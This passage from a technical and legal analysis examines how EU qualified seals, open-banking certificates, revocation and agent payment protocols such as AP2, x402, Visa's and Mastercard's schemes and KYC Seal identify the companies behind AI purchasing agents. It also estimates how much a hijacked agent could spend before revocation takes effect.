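Rowan is supposed to request the revocation, but a dishonest or bankrupt firm may not. The provider shares responsibility for keeping the certificate up to date, but may not hear of the withdrawal. The EBA therefore described a process in which a supervisor can ask the provider to revoke a certificate. Under ETSI's rules, the provider must do so within 24 hours if the request is authentic and the firm has lost its licence or one of the roles in the certificate. If the supervisor reports a change without requesting revocation, the provider has to investigate, which can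 take longer.

Supervisors do not have to take part in this process. In April 2019, 18 of 28 national supervisors intended to follow it, five, including those of Germany, France and Ireland, did not, and five expressed no view (EBA, 2019). Estonia, one of the last five, had joined by the time of the EBA's *List of email addresses of the national competent authorities* (2022). Even a participating supervisor may decide not to request revocation in a particular case.

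Banks can look up the firm in a public register to find some of what its certificate does not show, such as whether a Belgian firm may operate in Spain. The EBA's 2019 answers allow this check but do not require it, and a bank must not let it delay customers or discourage them from using the firm.

Registers also have delays. A national authority should update its register when the withdrawal takes effect, and must pass the change to the EBA's central register by the end of the day. Retail Banker International reported that the central register published updates twice a day and that national authorities supplied theirs once a day. A bank that checks the central register at noon could still accept a firm that lost its licence that morning.

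The same problem would arise if Hazel added the agent's spending limit to Alder's certificate as a voluntary attribute. Each time Alder changed the limit, Hazel would have to revoke the certificate and issue another. It is better to use the certificate only to identify the company and to put the limit in a separate mandate that expires after a month.

### UK firms after Brexit

After Brexit, UK payment firms kept their names and keys but lost the right to serve EU customers under a UK licence at the end of 2020. Their certificates still identified them correctly, but the EBA (2020) announced that the certificates would no longer meet Article 34 because the firms would have no authorisation number from an EU country. It called on certificate providers to revoke them to prevent unauthorised access to accounts at EU banks.

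This also affected payments within the UK. British law had copied Article 34, so a London firm needed a qualified certificate to identify itself to a London bank. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, explains in *Amendments to the open banking identification requirements (eIDAS certificates)* (2020) that the EU system could not issue certificates for use only in the UK, and that the UK had no qualified providers to issue them. More than two million customers used open banking in the UK.

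The FCA therefore required banks to accept at least one other kind of certificate, from an independent issuer that had verified the firm's identity. The certificate had to contain the firm's name, supervisor and registration number, and the issuer had to revoke it as soon as the firm lost its authorisation. Banks also had to check for themselves that the firm was authorised, which EU rules had left optional. Because many firms still used older certificates from the industry body that ran UK open banking, the FCA allowed a transition period until the end of June 2021.

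### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which will continue to develop it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats an agent that runs on a language model as "a potential attacker". It therefore requires signatures to protect what the agent passes on, and ordinary code with fixed rules, not a language model, to check those signatures.

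AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how the agent pays and goes to the firm that supplies the payment credentials, the seller's payment processor and sometimes the card network. If the user approves the exact purchase, the user signs both. If the agent is to buy on its own, the user first signs "open" mandates that contain the agent's limits and public key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The seller signs the checkout, which lists the goods and the price, and a hash of this signed checkout links the two closed mandates.

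The open mandate resembles Alder's sealed mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes constraints for the amount of a payment, the total budget, the permitted sellers and the dates. Alder could express both its 100-euro and its 5,000-euro limit, but it would have to be careful with the units, because the documentation defines the payment limit as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A program that read "100" as cents would limit Alder's agent to payments of one euro.

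The firm that supplies the payment credentials is well placed to keep the running total for the budget, since the agent needs that firm for each payment. Cedar sees only the limits it needs to verify the checkout, so it need not learn how much Alder is prepared to pay. AP2 does not yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, which rules out Alder's sub-agents for now. AP2's constraint on the goods in an order also does not let one mandate cover several checkouts, which is awkward for a company that buys the same data 125 times a month.

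A seller can trust the signature on a mandate either because it recognises the user's credential or because the agent's provider is on a list of providers it trusts. In the second case, the provider's key signs the mandate instead of the user's, so Cedar depends on the provider's assurance that Alder consented.

Neither method necessarily gives Cedar the registered name of a company. In AP2's mandates, a seller has an identifier, a name and optionally a website, while the agent is represented only by a public key. The mandates have a dedicated field for the legal name of the payment initiation firm, Rowan in this example, but not for the operator's name.

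Alder could fill this gap by signing the open mandates with its seal key. The mandates use a common format for signed data, and ETSI has a standard for sealing such data. An employee could approve the limits on screen, as AP2 expects of a user, before Alder's gatekeeper requested the seal. Cedar could seal the checkout in return, to give Alder proof of the price. Both companies' software would have to recognise the seal certificates, since AP2 does not require sellers to check the EU trusted lists.

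The agent's provider could also use a seal. AP2 is designed to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for orders and checkouts. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires a platform that vouches for its users to publish at least one public key in its profile. If the platform sealed that profile, sellers could check which company the key belonged to, but the seal would identify the platform, not Alder.

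AP2 was still in early pilots in July 2026, with no growth in adoption, according to *AP2*, a note from the website-analysis company Lumar.

### x402

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, launched x402 in 2025 for small payments between programs. Alder's agent requests data from Cedar's server, which replies with the standard web code 402, "Payment Required", and gives the price, the token to pay in and the wallet address to pay. For dollar stablecoins, the agent usually uses its wallet key to sign an authorisation containing both wallet addresses, the amount, the period in which the transfer is valid and a one-time number. The agent then repeats its request with the authorisation attached. Cedar, or a facilitator acting for it, submits the authorisation to the blockchain, and Cedar's server delivers the data.

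The token's program on the blockchain checks the signature against the payer's address. No registry confirms the payer's identity, and the basic payment message doesn't include either company's name. If Cedar receives the money before it delivers, it may not care who paid. The payer's name matters more if Cedar has to screen its customers, send an invoice or restrict how they use the data.

Alder could seal a statement that lists the agent's wallet address and have the agent send it with the payment. Alder could also link the payment to a particular order by using the hash of the sealed order as the payment's one-time number. This would fit because the number is 32 bytes long, the same length as a common type of hash. Anyone with the order could then confirm that the payment belonged to it. Standard x402 software normally picks the number at random, so Alder would have to adapt the software.

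AP2 and x402 can also work together. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent uses signed mandates to show its authority and x402 to make the transfer.

### Visa and Mastercard

The card networks, by contrast, already have contracts with banks and, through those banks, with sellers. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare in October 2025. Under the published design, an approved agent signs its requests to a seller's website. The signature covers the site and page, the time, a one-time number and whether the agent is browsing or paying. The seller's software looks up the agent's public key in a directory that Visa maintains. Separate signed data can help the seller recognise the customer and process the payment.

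Cedar can see from the directory that Visa has accepted the agent. The company that registered the agent's public key will often be the agent's provider rather than its operator. Visa could identify that company to sellers by asking it to seal the key and letting sellers see the seal. Alder could also add its own seal to an order, outside Visa's signature.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives registered agents tokens that replace the card number and work only for a particular agent under agreed conditions. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, an open specification it developed with Google. In its chain of signatures, the card issuer or a similar firm vouches for the user's key, the user signs the limits, and the agent signs the purchase within them. The chain therefore starts with a bank that has already checked its customer's identity. The bank knows that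 Alder holds the card, but Cedar does not necessarily learn Alder's registered name. A company could put its qualified seal on the limits where a consumer would sign.

None of these agent schemes requires a qualified seal, and no public pilot seems to have added one. The closest work is probably a TU Berlin research protocol for agents that pay in stablecoins.

| Scheme | Who signs what | What the trust depends on | Company named | Where a qualified seal could go |
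|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open banking | The licensed firm seals its request, if the bank requires seals | EU trusted lists and supervisors' registers | The licensed firm | On the request, if the key is in a qualified device |
| AP2 | The user or agent provider signs the limits, the agent signs the purchase, and the seller signs the checkout | The user's credential or a list of trusted agent providers | A legal-name field only for the payment initiation firm | On the open mandates and the checkout |
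| x402 | The payer's wallet key signs the transfer | The blockchain | None | On the order, or on a statement that lists the wallet |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its web requests | Visa's directory | Often the agent's provider | On the agent's key when it is registered |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | The issuer vouches for the user's key, the user signs the limits, and the agent signs the purchase | The card issuer | Not necessarily the operator | On the limits |

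### Whether private registries are enough

Card networks may not need eIDAS. Cedar mainly wants to be paid, and a card network can arrange that without telling Cedar who Alder is. The network has rules for disputes, can exclude a bad agent worldwide and can bind its members by contract. Checking one directory is also much easier for a small seller than processing the trusted lists of some thirty countries.

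The UK's experience partly supports this argument. After Brexit, firms could identify themselves with certificates from an industry body instead of a qualified provider, and open banking continued. But the FCA had set conditions for those certificates, and banks still had to check whether a firm was authorised. A card network's directory of agents does not automatically have similar public rules or an official register.

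A private registry also lets its owner decide who may take part. EU open banking rules limit this power. A bank that makes licensed firms complete additional registrations may be creating an illegal obstacle, although the EBA does not treat every registration as one. Alder might have a valid seal certificate and still be unable to trade with Cedar's agent if a network rejected Alder's agent or took months to approve it.

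The network's rules also apply only to payments made through the network, so they would not help Cedar with a bank transfer, a stablecoin payment or an order on credit. If Alder resold Cedar's data in breach of its licence, Cedar would need to know which company to sue, even if Alder had paid in full and on time. The network or card issuer might be able to identify Alder but would not necessarily tell Cedar its name. A signature from an agent in a private directory does not by itself carry the presumption of origin in Article 35.

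For a 40-euro card purchase, the private registry is probably enough, and a qualified seal would add cost for little benefit. The seal is more useful when Cedar supplies goods before payment, accepts money outside the card networks or needs to enforce continuing obligations against Alder. Cedar can also use both. The card network then secures the payment, and Alder's seal identifies the company that placed the order.

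## A test case: two sealed agents paying in stablecoins

Public blockchains record which address paid which, but not which companies control those addresses. *Know Your Contract* (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, 2026) proposes using qualified seals to link addresses to the companies that control them. Three of the four authors work at TU Berlin and one at the auditing firm Baker Tilly in Hamburg.

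The paper's first version, from January 2026, includes an eight-step protocol in which two agents check each other's companies and then pay in stablecoins. A later version, from April 2026 or later, omits this protocol and describes KYC Seal, a system that verifies seals directly on the Ethereum blockchain. In both versions, a company seals the address of a smart contract (a program on the blockchain), not individual payments.

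### The eight steps

Suppose that Alder and Cedar each have a smart contract for their agent and have sealed its address. Alder's agent wants data for 40 euros and will pay in a euro stablecoin. The protocol then runs like this:

1. Alder's agent discovers Cedar's agent and the address of its contract.
2. It fetches Cedar's seal for that contract.
3. It validates the seal against the EU trusted lists.
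4. It signs a payment authorisation for 40 euros.
5. Cedar's agent fetches Alder's seal.
6. It validates that seal in the same way.
7. A facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, and the tokens move.
8. Cedar's agent delivers the data.

Alder's agent checks Cedar's seal before it signs anything. The check is useful because discovery proves nothing about the seller, so anyone can advertise market data under Cedar's name. A fraudster could copy Cedar's seal, but the seal covers Cedar's payment address, so an agent that pays only the sealed address would still pay Cedar.

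The checks listed for step 3 do not include revocation, which leaves a gap in the validation. Suppose Hazel revokes Alder's certificate on Monday after a theft. On Tuesday the signature is still mathematically correct, the certificate has not expired and Hazel is still on the Austrian list. If Cedar's software made only the listed checks in step 6, it would accept a seal that the thief had just made. Ordinary validation software would check for revocation, so Cedar should use that instead of writing its own from the list.

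The order of the steps favours Cedar. Alder's agent signs the payment in step 4, before Cedar has checked Alder's seal. If the seal then fails the check, Cedar should stop, but it already has a valid authorisation and could collect 40 euros without delivering anything. Alder's agent can limit this risk by setting the authorisation to expire after a few minutes. Some tokens also let the payer cancel an authorisation, but Cedar might submit it first. It would be safer for Cedar's agent to check Alder's seal before asking for payment.

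Alder also pays before it receives the data. If Cedar never delivers, no card network can reverse the payment, but Alder at least has the registered name of the company that owes it a refund.

### What connects the sealed contract to the payment

Alder has sealed the address of a smart contract, but a different key may sign the payment. x402 usually uses the type of authorisation defined in Ethereum's *ERC-3009*, under which the token's program moves the money only if the signature matches the payer's address. A smart contract has an address but no private key, so it cannot sign, which is why the standard "does not apply to smart contract accounts". Alder's agent therefore has to pay from an ordinary account, whose address Alder has not sealed.

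An impostor could exploit this because Alder's seal is public. The impostor could point Cedar to Alder's contract, let Cedar validate the genuine seal, and pay the 40 euros from another wallet. Cedar would deliver the data and record Alder as the customer. If the impostor then resold the data in breach of Cedar's licence, Cedar would pursue the wrong company. The problem affects only the buyer's side, because an authorisation can name a smart contract as the payee.

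The simplest remedy is again for Alder to include the agent's paying address in the sealed data, so that Cedar can compare it with the payer's address in the authorisation.

Alternatively, the sealed contract could itself be the wallet. *ERC-7598* (Zhang and Chan, 2024) proposes a draft extension in which the token's program calls the payer's contract to check whether a signature is acceptable. Alder's contract could accept signatures from the agent's key, and the payer's address would then be the sealed address. The software documentation site Docs.rs lists an x402 library that already supports such wallets.

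Zhang and Chan warn that security then depends on the contract's own check. If Alder's contract accepted signatures too easily, strangers could spend Alder's money. The contract also receives a hash of the payment rather than a readable amount, and by convention it may not change stored data during the check. It therefore cannot add 40 euros to a running total at that point, so Alder would have to enforce its monthly limit elsewhere.

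The older design in *Signing Blockchain Transactions Using Qualified Certificates* integrates qualified signatures with the blockchain transactions themselves. This ties the signer closely to each payment but has the same drawback for small purchases as sealing every order.

The seal covers a wallet's address, not the program at that address or the person who controls it. If the wallet's contract is upgradeable, its owner can replace the program after Alder has sealed the address. Alder might also transfer the contract to another firm and forget to remove the seal.

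The first version's payment example does not match x402 either. It uses the function receiveWithAuthorization, which only the payee may call. According to x402's *Exact Scheme*, the facilitator calls transferWithAuthorization, which anyone may call. A signature for one function does not work for the other, so an ordinary facilitator could not settle the payment in the example.

Cedar could make the example work by having the facilitator call Cedar's contract, which would then call the token's program as the payee. Cedar's contract could also check Alder's seal in the same transaction. If the check failed, the blockchain would undo the whole transaction, so no money would move. With x402's usual function, the tokens arrive without running any of Cedar's code.

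### Whether the payment needs a licensed firm

The first version's legal analysis treats the payment as a transfer with no intermediary. If that is right, neither Alder nor Cedar needs a payment licence, because each acts only for itself.

Under the EU's Regulation on markets in crypto-assets (MiCA), a stablecoin tied to one official currency is an e-money token. The EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on the interplay* (2025) explains that such tokens are also "funds" under PSD2, the payment services directive, so a firm that moves them for others may be providing a payment service. The EBA advises national authorities to treat these transfers as a payment service whenever a firm offers and carries them out for clients, whatever their purpose. It makes an exception for firms that help clients buy crypto-assets with e-money tokens, but that exception does not apply here because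 Cedar sells market data.

If Alder controls its own wallet and Cedar itself submits the authorisation to the blockchain, nobody acts for a client and the first version's conclusion holds.

It does not hold if a payment provider keeps the wallet for Alder. The EBA regards keeping the wallet as a payment service, and the wallet as a payment account, if the client can use it to send tokens to and receive them from third parties. The provider also has to apply strong customer authentication before a transfer, which is awkward when an agent pays at an hour when nobody is available to authenticate. EU rules allow an exemption for dedicated corporate payment processes, but the supervisor must be satisfied that they are secure enough.

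A firm could also become such a provider by accident. If the company that hosts Alder's agent also holds the wallet's private key, it may be providing custody under MiCA, even though it thinks of itself as a software business.

The facilitator in step 7 is a harder case. It never holds the tokens or Alder's key, and it cannot change the amount or the payee because Alder's signature covers both. PSD2 exempts technical service providers that never possess the money, and a recital of MiCA excludes the validators and nodes that confirm transactions. The EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on the supervisory priorities* (2026) gives an example of a transfer that may need a licence, but the firm in that example also has custody of the client's tokens.

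On the other hand, the service a facilitator offers customers such as Cedar is moving tokens from one address to another. Socket's *@x402/evm*, a page about a widely downloaded x402 software package, describes the facilitator component as for "payment processors that verify and execute on-chain transactions". The EBA's 2026 opinion also says that executing transfers may be a payment service even if the client's wallet is not a payment account. The PSD2 exemption is for firms that support somebody else's payment service, and a direct transfer from Alder to Cedar involves no such service.

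The second argument seems slightly stronger, so a facilitator with EU customers would be wise to get a licence or a licensed partner. A national authority could still reasonably decide otherwise, and the EBA's opinions are non-binding advice to authorities. They are also meant to apply only until new payment legislation replaces PSD2.

The question became more urgent soon after the first version appeared. A transition period for unlicensed crypto firms ended on 2 March 2026, and the EBA advised authorities to stop firms that had not applied for a licence from providing these services. More than 100 firms had applied or made informal contact by February. Cedar can avoid the question by submitting its authorisations itself, but it would then have to pay the network fees, normally in the blockchain's own currency.

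### Whether a seal satisfies customer due diligence

The first version also claims that identifying a company by its seal satisfies customer due diligence, the checks that anti-money-laundering law requires of banks, crypto firms and some other businesses. This goes too far, because identification is only one of the legal duties the paper itself lists. A firm with these duties must also find out who ultimately owns the customer, understand the purpose of the business relationship, watch for unusual transactions, and check the customer against sanctions lists.

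The seal identifies the operator well, and a bank could start its search for the owners with the registration number in the certificate. If it looked unusual for Alder's agent to buy data at night from a company in another country, the bank would still have to ask why.

Cedar probably has no such duties, because selling market data does not normally bring a company under these rules. The rules are more likely to apply to Alder's payment provider, or to the facilitator if it needs a licence. The claim about due diligence therefore matters most to these intermediaries, which the legal analysis leaves out.

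### How KYC Seal registers a certificate

With KYC Seal, smart contracts make the checks, so Cedar does not need to run validation software on its own server. These checks used to be expensive because Ethereum charges a fee, known as gas, for every step of a calculation, and it had no built-in function for P-256, an elliptic curve common in European certificates. An elliptic curve is the mathematical structure on which this type of signature depends, and Ethereum's own signatures use a different one. An upgrade in December 2025 added a function for P-256, which according to Vaziry and colleagues made the system economical.

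A governing body first copies Hazel's service certificate into a contract called TrustedList. Anyone can then submit Alder's certificate to a registry contract, which does the following:

1. It confirms that TrustedList contains Hazel's service and shows it as valid.
2. It extracts the part of the certificate that Hazel signed and calculates its SHA-256 hash. This hash becomes the certificate's identifier, and the registry stops if it already has an entry with that identifier.
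3. It tests Hazel's signature on the hash with Hazel's public key.
4. It reads Alder's public key, company identifier, validity dates and serial number from the signed part.
5. It checks that the certificate is within its validity dates, then stores the data and marks the certificate as active.

The registry reads Alder's identifier from the bytes that Hazel signed. The person who submits the certificate does not enter Alder's name or number separately, so nobody can combine Hazel's genuine signature with another company's identifier.

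### How the company seals its contract

Alder's certificate is now on the blockchain, but nothing connects it to a particular contract. The contract's owner has to approve the certificate for sealing. Alder then uses its seal key, outside the blockchain, to sign this value:

*payload* = keccak256(abi.encode(*domSep*, *target*, *cid*, *lpid*, *envelopeHash*))

Here keccak256 is Ethereum's usual hash function, and abi.encode arranges the five items in a standard layout. Each item prevents a different kind of misuse.

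| Item | Meaning | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| *domSep* | A hash of the text "KYCSeal-v1" | Reuse of a signature that Alder made for another purpose |
| *target* | The address of Alder's contract | Reuse of the seal for another contract |
| *cid* | The number of the blockchain | Reuse on another blockchain, where the same address may belong to someone else |
| *lpid* | The company identifier from the certificate | Registration of the seal under another company's identifier |
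| *envelopeHash* | A hash of a file in CAdES, a standard seal format, with the sealed data | Replacement of that file later |

Anyone can submit the finished signature. The registry checks the owner's approval and Hazel's status again, verifies the signature with Alder's public key, and stores the seal as active.

Requiring the owner's approval prevents a company with a genuine certificate from putting its own name on Alder's contract, perhaps to claim credit for Alder's payment history. Alder's signature is also required because otherwise anyone could deploy a contract and claim that it belonged to Alder.

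The payload has no field for the agent's key or spending limit. Alder could put both in the CAdES file, but the registry stores only the file's hash, so a smart contract could not read them there. Cedar's server would need the file itself to read the agent's limit of 100 euros per payment.

The address Alder seals must also be a contract built on a template called SealedContract. An ordinary account cannot meet this requirement because it contains no program of its own. Contracts already on the blockchain often cannot be changed, so Alder might have to deploy a new one. Requiring a contract worsens the mismatch with ERC-3009, which supports payments only from ordinary accounts. Alder's paying address can have a KYC Seal only if the token also accepts signatures from contract wallets.

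### The check at each use

When Cedar's contract deals with Alder's contract, it queries the registry to check that the seal is still valid. The registry first confirms that the stored seal is active and belongs to this blockchain, then that Alder's certificate is active and within its validity dates, and finally that Hazel's service is still valid in TrustedList.

None of this requires testing a signature. If Alder's agent makes 125 purchases in a month, the two signature tests at registration cover all of them. The later version also provides ways to deactivate a seal or certificate early, including Hazel's revocation list.

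The repeated check should be cheap, but its exact cost is unknown. Vaziry and colleagues said they would publish a reference implementation, a formal security analysis and measurements of the gas costs, but none of the three seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The cost of registration may matter more, because reading a certificate byte by byte takes a smart contract a lot of computation.

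A positive answer means only that some company has sealed the contract. If Cedar wants to deal only with Alder, its contract also has to read the stored identifier and check that it is Alder's.

The answer also applies only to the present. Alder's certificate expires on 1 March 2028, and after that the check will fail even if Cedar asks about a purchase from 2026. Cedar would have to reconstruct the earlier state from the blockchain's history. Because the check only reads the blockchain, it leaves no record there unless it is part of a transaction. ETSI's *Standardization requirements for Smart Contracts based on Electronic Ledgers* (2025) recommends recording every successful validation on which someone relies, to prevent later disputes about origin and integrity. Cedar should therefore save the result with the order.

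### The copied trusted list

KYC Seal depends on the people who maintain TrustedList. Vaziry and colleagues say these maintainers copy providers' certificates from the List of Trusted Lists, but that list contains only pointers to some thirty national lists. The maintainers would have to collect the certificates from the national lists and keep up with every change.

If they added a false key, whoever held the matching private key could issue a certificate in any company's name, much as the intruder at DigiNotar did for websites. If they were slow to remove a provider that had lost its status, contracts would keep accepting its certificates. Vaziry and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the trust people place in browser makers' lists of certificate issuers.

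They suggest four ways to run the list. An administrator could maintain it, as in their current prototype, or Ethereum's developers could build it into the network's software. Each user could choose which providers to trust. The European Commission could publish the official list directly on the blockchain, which would remove the need for a separate copy but require the Commission to agree.

They also recommend a public log of changes, a delay before new keys take effect, and approval by several parties for both additions and removals. The delay is sensible because it gives others time to notice a false key. Requiring several approvals for a removal is more questionable, because if someone broke into Hazel on a Friday night, its certificates might still be accepted until enough people had voted. Perhaps one maintainer should be able to suspend a provider immediately, with the others deciding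 later whether to remove it.

For a 40-euro purchase, Cedar's server can download the official lists and validate Alder's seal itself, as in the first version, so it doesn't have to trust a copy. KYC Seal is more useful when a smart contract has to decide something without outside help, such as whether to release money to an identified company.

### The parser and the certificates it accepts

The registry uses a parser to read certificates. A certificate is a series of nested fields, each with a type code and a length, and the parser has to find the right ones. A mistake could make it read the wrong bytes as the company identifier. An applicant might exploit such a mistake by hiding a bank's identifier in a harmless-looking field of a genuine certificate. Hazel's signature would be correct, but the registry would store the bank's identifier.

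Nobody has proved mathematically that the parser always reads certificates correctly. Vaziry and colleagues acknowledge this and list a formally verified parser as future work. They designed the current one to reject anything unexpected, which reduces the risk of misreading a certificate but also excludes many legitimate ones.

The parser would reject Alder's own certificate because it accepts only identifiers that begin with LEIXG, the prefix for a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), and Alder's is NTRBE-0123456789. Alder could obtain an LEI and ask Hazel for a new certificate, but Hazel might hesitate because the European Commission's rules call for the official registration number in this field. Most European companies would also have to apply for an LEI first.

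The registry also verifies only P-256 signatures, so Alder's key and Hazel's certificate-signing key must both use that curve. If Hazel signs with RSA, as in the earlier example with *n* and *e*, the registry cannot verify its signature, even though the certificate is valid under EU law.

### Whether the contract's seal is a qualified seal

KYC Seal's name suggests that a successful check proves a qualified seal, but this is doubtful for two reasons.

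The check does not show where Alder keeps its key, because the parser extracts only four items from the certificate and the code for a qualified device is not one of them. Vaziry and colleagues also take their term for the certificate from ETSI's open-banking standard, and open-banking seals do not need such a device. A company could therefore probably register a seal that is only advanced, not qualified, and so lacks the presumption in Article 35 of eIDAS.

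The form of the signature is unusual too. The first version used SHA-256 as its hash function. The later one uses SHA-256 for the certificate but has Alder sign a Keccak hash, and the registry receives only the two numbers that make up the signature. Ethereum's Keccak is an early form of the SHA-3 standard and gives different results from the final version. Vaziry and colleagues write that a qualified seal must use cryptographic methods that comply with the Commission's rules, and they point to ETSI's list of suitable algorithms. Ethereum's Keccak is not one of the standard hash functions on that list.

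Using a Keccak hash does not necessarily disqualify the signature. The cited rules concern digital identity wallets, and the eIDAS Regulation's definition of a qualified seal does not specify a hash function. If a certified device made the signature with Alder's certified key, and any change to the data would be detectable, the signature may well meet the legal requirements. The device might not be able to tell a Keccak hash from a SHA-256 hash, since both are 32 bytes long.

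*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/248* (2026) lists the seal formats that public bodies must recognise when they require an advanced seal for an online service. The list includes CAdES but not a bare pair of numbers. Public bodies have to accept another format only if the provider's home country, here Austria, offers a suitable way to validate it. This method must be free and online, and where possible, other member states must be able to use it automatically. These rules do not apply to a private seller such as Cedar, and they do not bar a seal in another format from being qualified. A court might therefore have to decide whether such a seal is qualified, with help from a technical expert.

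Cedar can avoid most of this uncertainty by asking Alder for the CAdES file. If the file contains a qualified seal in the standard format and names both the contract and the agent's paying address, ordinary software can validate the seal and the presumption covers those statements. Cedar should also check that the file's Keccak hash matches the one on the blockchain, to confirm that it has the file Alder registered.

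## Revoking the certificate, the delegation and the agent

Suppose Alder discovers that someone has taken over its purchasing agent. Alder can withdraw the agent's mandate or key, cut off the agent's money, or ask Hazel to revoke Alder's seal certificate. Each step stops something different. Alder could also lose the use of its qualified seal if the Austrian supervisor withdrew Hazel's qualified status.

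| What ends | Who can end it | How Cedar finds out | What stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel's qualified status | The Austrian supervisor | The Austrian trusted list | Qualified seals made before the withdrawal |
| Alder's seal certificate | Hazel, usually at Alder's request | Hazel's revocation list or status service | Seals made before the revocation |
| The agent's mandate or key | Alder | Whatever channel Alder has set up | Alder's certificate and its other mandates |
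| The agent's access to money | Alder or its payment provider | A payment fails | Settled payments, and the mandate itself |

In the last row's case, if Alder only empties the agent's wallet, the agent still has a valid mandate, so it can order on credit from any seller who allows it.

Under Article 20 of the European Union's eIDAS Regulation, a cybersecurity or data-protection authority can tell the supervisor that Hazel has breached the rules that authority enforces. If the breach is serious enough, the supervisor must withdraw Hazel's qualified status, and the article mentions no deadline for fixing the breach in these cases. Once the trusted list shows the withdrawal, Alder's new seals no longer count as qualified, even though Hazel has not revoked Alder's certificate and Alder has done nothing wrong.

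### How a seal certificate ends

Under Article 24(3), a provider that decides to revoke a certificate must record the revocation in its database and publish it within 24 hours of receiving the request. Hazel has to check within that time that the request comes from Alder, because otherwise a competitor could stop Alder from sealing by phoning in a false request. ETSI's draft standard for certificate issuers (2024) separates the service that handles revocation requests from the one that publishes the results, and either can cause a delay.

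The revocation takes effect when Hazel publishes it, not when Alder asks for it. If Alder asks at three on Thursday and Hazel publishes at two on Friday, Hazel has met the deadline, but the certificate stayed valid for those 23 hours. An order the thief sealed on Thursday evening can therefore have a valid qualified seal, and a court would have to presume it came from Alder. Alder's request would help rebut the presumption, but Alder would still have to prove its case.

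Article 38 makes revocation permanent. If the alarm turns out to be false, Hazel cannot restore the certificate, and Alder has to obtain a new one. Member states may also allow temporary suspension. A suspended certificate loses its validity for a stated period, and the status service must show this. If Austrian law allows it, Alder could suspend its certificate while it investigates. A seal made during the suspension would presumably stay invalid afterwards, because the certificate has to be valid at the time of sealing.

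### Revocation lists, status queries and short lives

A revocation list is a signed file of the certificates that an issuer has revoked or suspended, as T1T's *CRLs and OCSP* explains. Cedar downloads Hazel's list and looks for the serial number of Alder's certificate. The list covers all of Hazel's customers, so Hazel does not learn which of them Cedar is dealing with.

However, a revocation list goes out of date. Entrust, a certificate company, issues a new list every 24 hours and makes each one valid for seven days, according to its *Certificate Revocation and Suspension*. A customer can request an extra list, which normally takes less than 15 minutes. A seller's software that kept using each list until it expired could accept a revoked certificate for almost a week. The EU's 24-hour limit on the age of status information prevents this for qualified seals only if the seller's software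 applies it.

With an online status query, Cedar asks Hazel's server about one certificate and receives a signed answer. The answer is usually more current than a revocation list, but the query takes time, fails if the server is down, and lets Hazel see that someone is dealing with Alder. Cedar can store the answer for a few minutes to avoid asking again for every order. Alder could also fetch the answer itself and attach it to the order, as long as Cedar checks how old the answer is.

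Article 24(4) requires providers to keep status information available after a certificate expires, so in 2030 Cedar can still check whether Hazel revoked Alder's certificate before it expired in March 2028.

Another approach is to let credentials expire so quickly that revocation hardly matters. DigiCert (2025) reported that the maximum life of website certificates would fall from 398 days to 200 and then to 100. Agents' credentials can expire much sooner. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, has no revocation system in its first version and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests about five minutes, because revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible" if recipients check tokens entirely offline. The agent then has to keep fetching new tokens, which causes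 a delay that grows with each level of delegation.

Alder could seal a mandate once a month and have an ordinary server issue the agent a short-lived pass under it. Sellers would then have to require both the mandate and the pass. Alder should not seal a new mandate every hour, because that would take 8,760 sealing operations a year, compared with 1,500 to seal every order.

### Why a timestamp protects old seals

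Articles 32 and 40 require the certificate to have been valid at the time of sealing. Revoking it later therefore does not invalidate Alder's earlier seals, as long as Cedar can show with a qualified timestamp that they were made before the revocation.

Article 42 requires the timestamp provider to bind the date and time to the data, take the time from an accurate source linked to Coordinated Universal Time, and sign or seal the result. Cedar sends the provider a hash of Alder's seal. Nobody could have calculated that hash before the seal existed, so a thief who makes a seal at five o'clock cannot get a two o'clock timestamp for it.

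Cedar should request the timestamp as soon as the order arrives, since it will need the proof. To save money, it could combine an hour's seals in a Merkle tree and timestamp only the root hash. But if Hazel revoked the certificate at 3:30 and Cedar timestamped the batch at 4:00, the timestamp would not show which seals came before the revocation.

Under the same rule, revoking a certificate does not invalidate the seals on earlier mandates. Suppose Alder seals a mandate on 1 December with a qualified timestamp, and Hazel revokes the certificate on 10 December. On 11 December the mandate still has a valid qualified seal, because the certificate was valid when Alder sealed it. If Cedar checks nothing else, it will go on accepting the hijacked agent's orders until the mandate expires on 31 December.

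Revoking the seal certificate therefore stops every agent that needs a new seal for each order, but it stops agents with sealed mandates only if sellers also require the certificate to be valid on the day of the order. Alder should write this condition into its mandates.

### How much a hijacked agent can spend

Alder's greatest possible loss can be estimated as

*L* = min(*M*, *r* × *a* × (*d* + *q* + *p* + *c*))

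where *r* is the number of payments per hour, *a* is the amount of each, and *M* is what remains of the mandate's limit. The four delays, in hours, are the time Alder takes to detect the problem (*d*) and request revocation (*q*), the time until publication (*p*), and the time for which recipients use stored information (*c*). The formula assumes that payments stop once recipients learn of the revocation and that something enforces the limit.

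If the hijacked agent pays 40 euros every 30 seconds, it makes 120 payments and spends 4,800 euros an hour.

| Delay | Loss without a limit | Loss with a limit of 5,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| A five-minute cache, with no other delay | 400 euros | 400 euros |
| Two hours to detect, one to request, 15 minutes to publish and a five-minute cache | 16,000 euros | 5,000 euros |
| 24 hours to publish, with no other delay | 115,200 euros | 5,000 euros |
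| From six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning | 302,400 euros | 5,000 euros |

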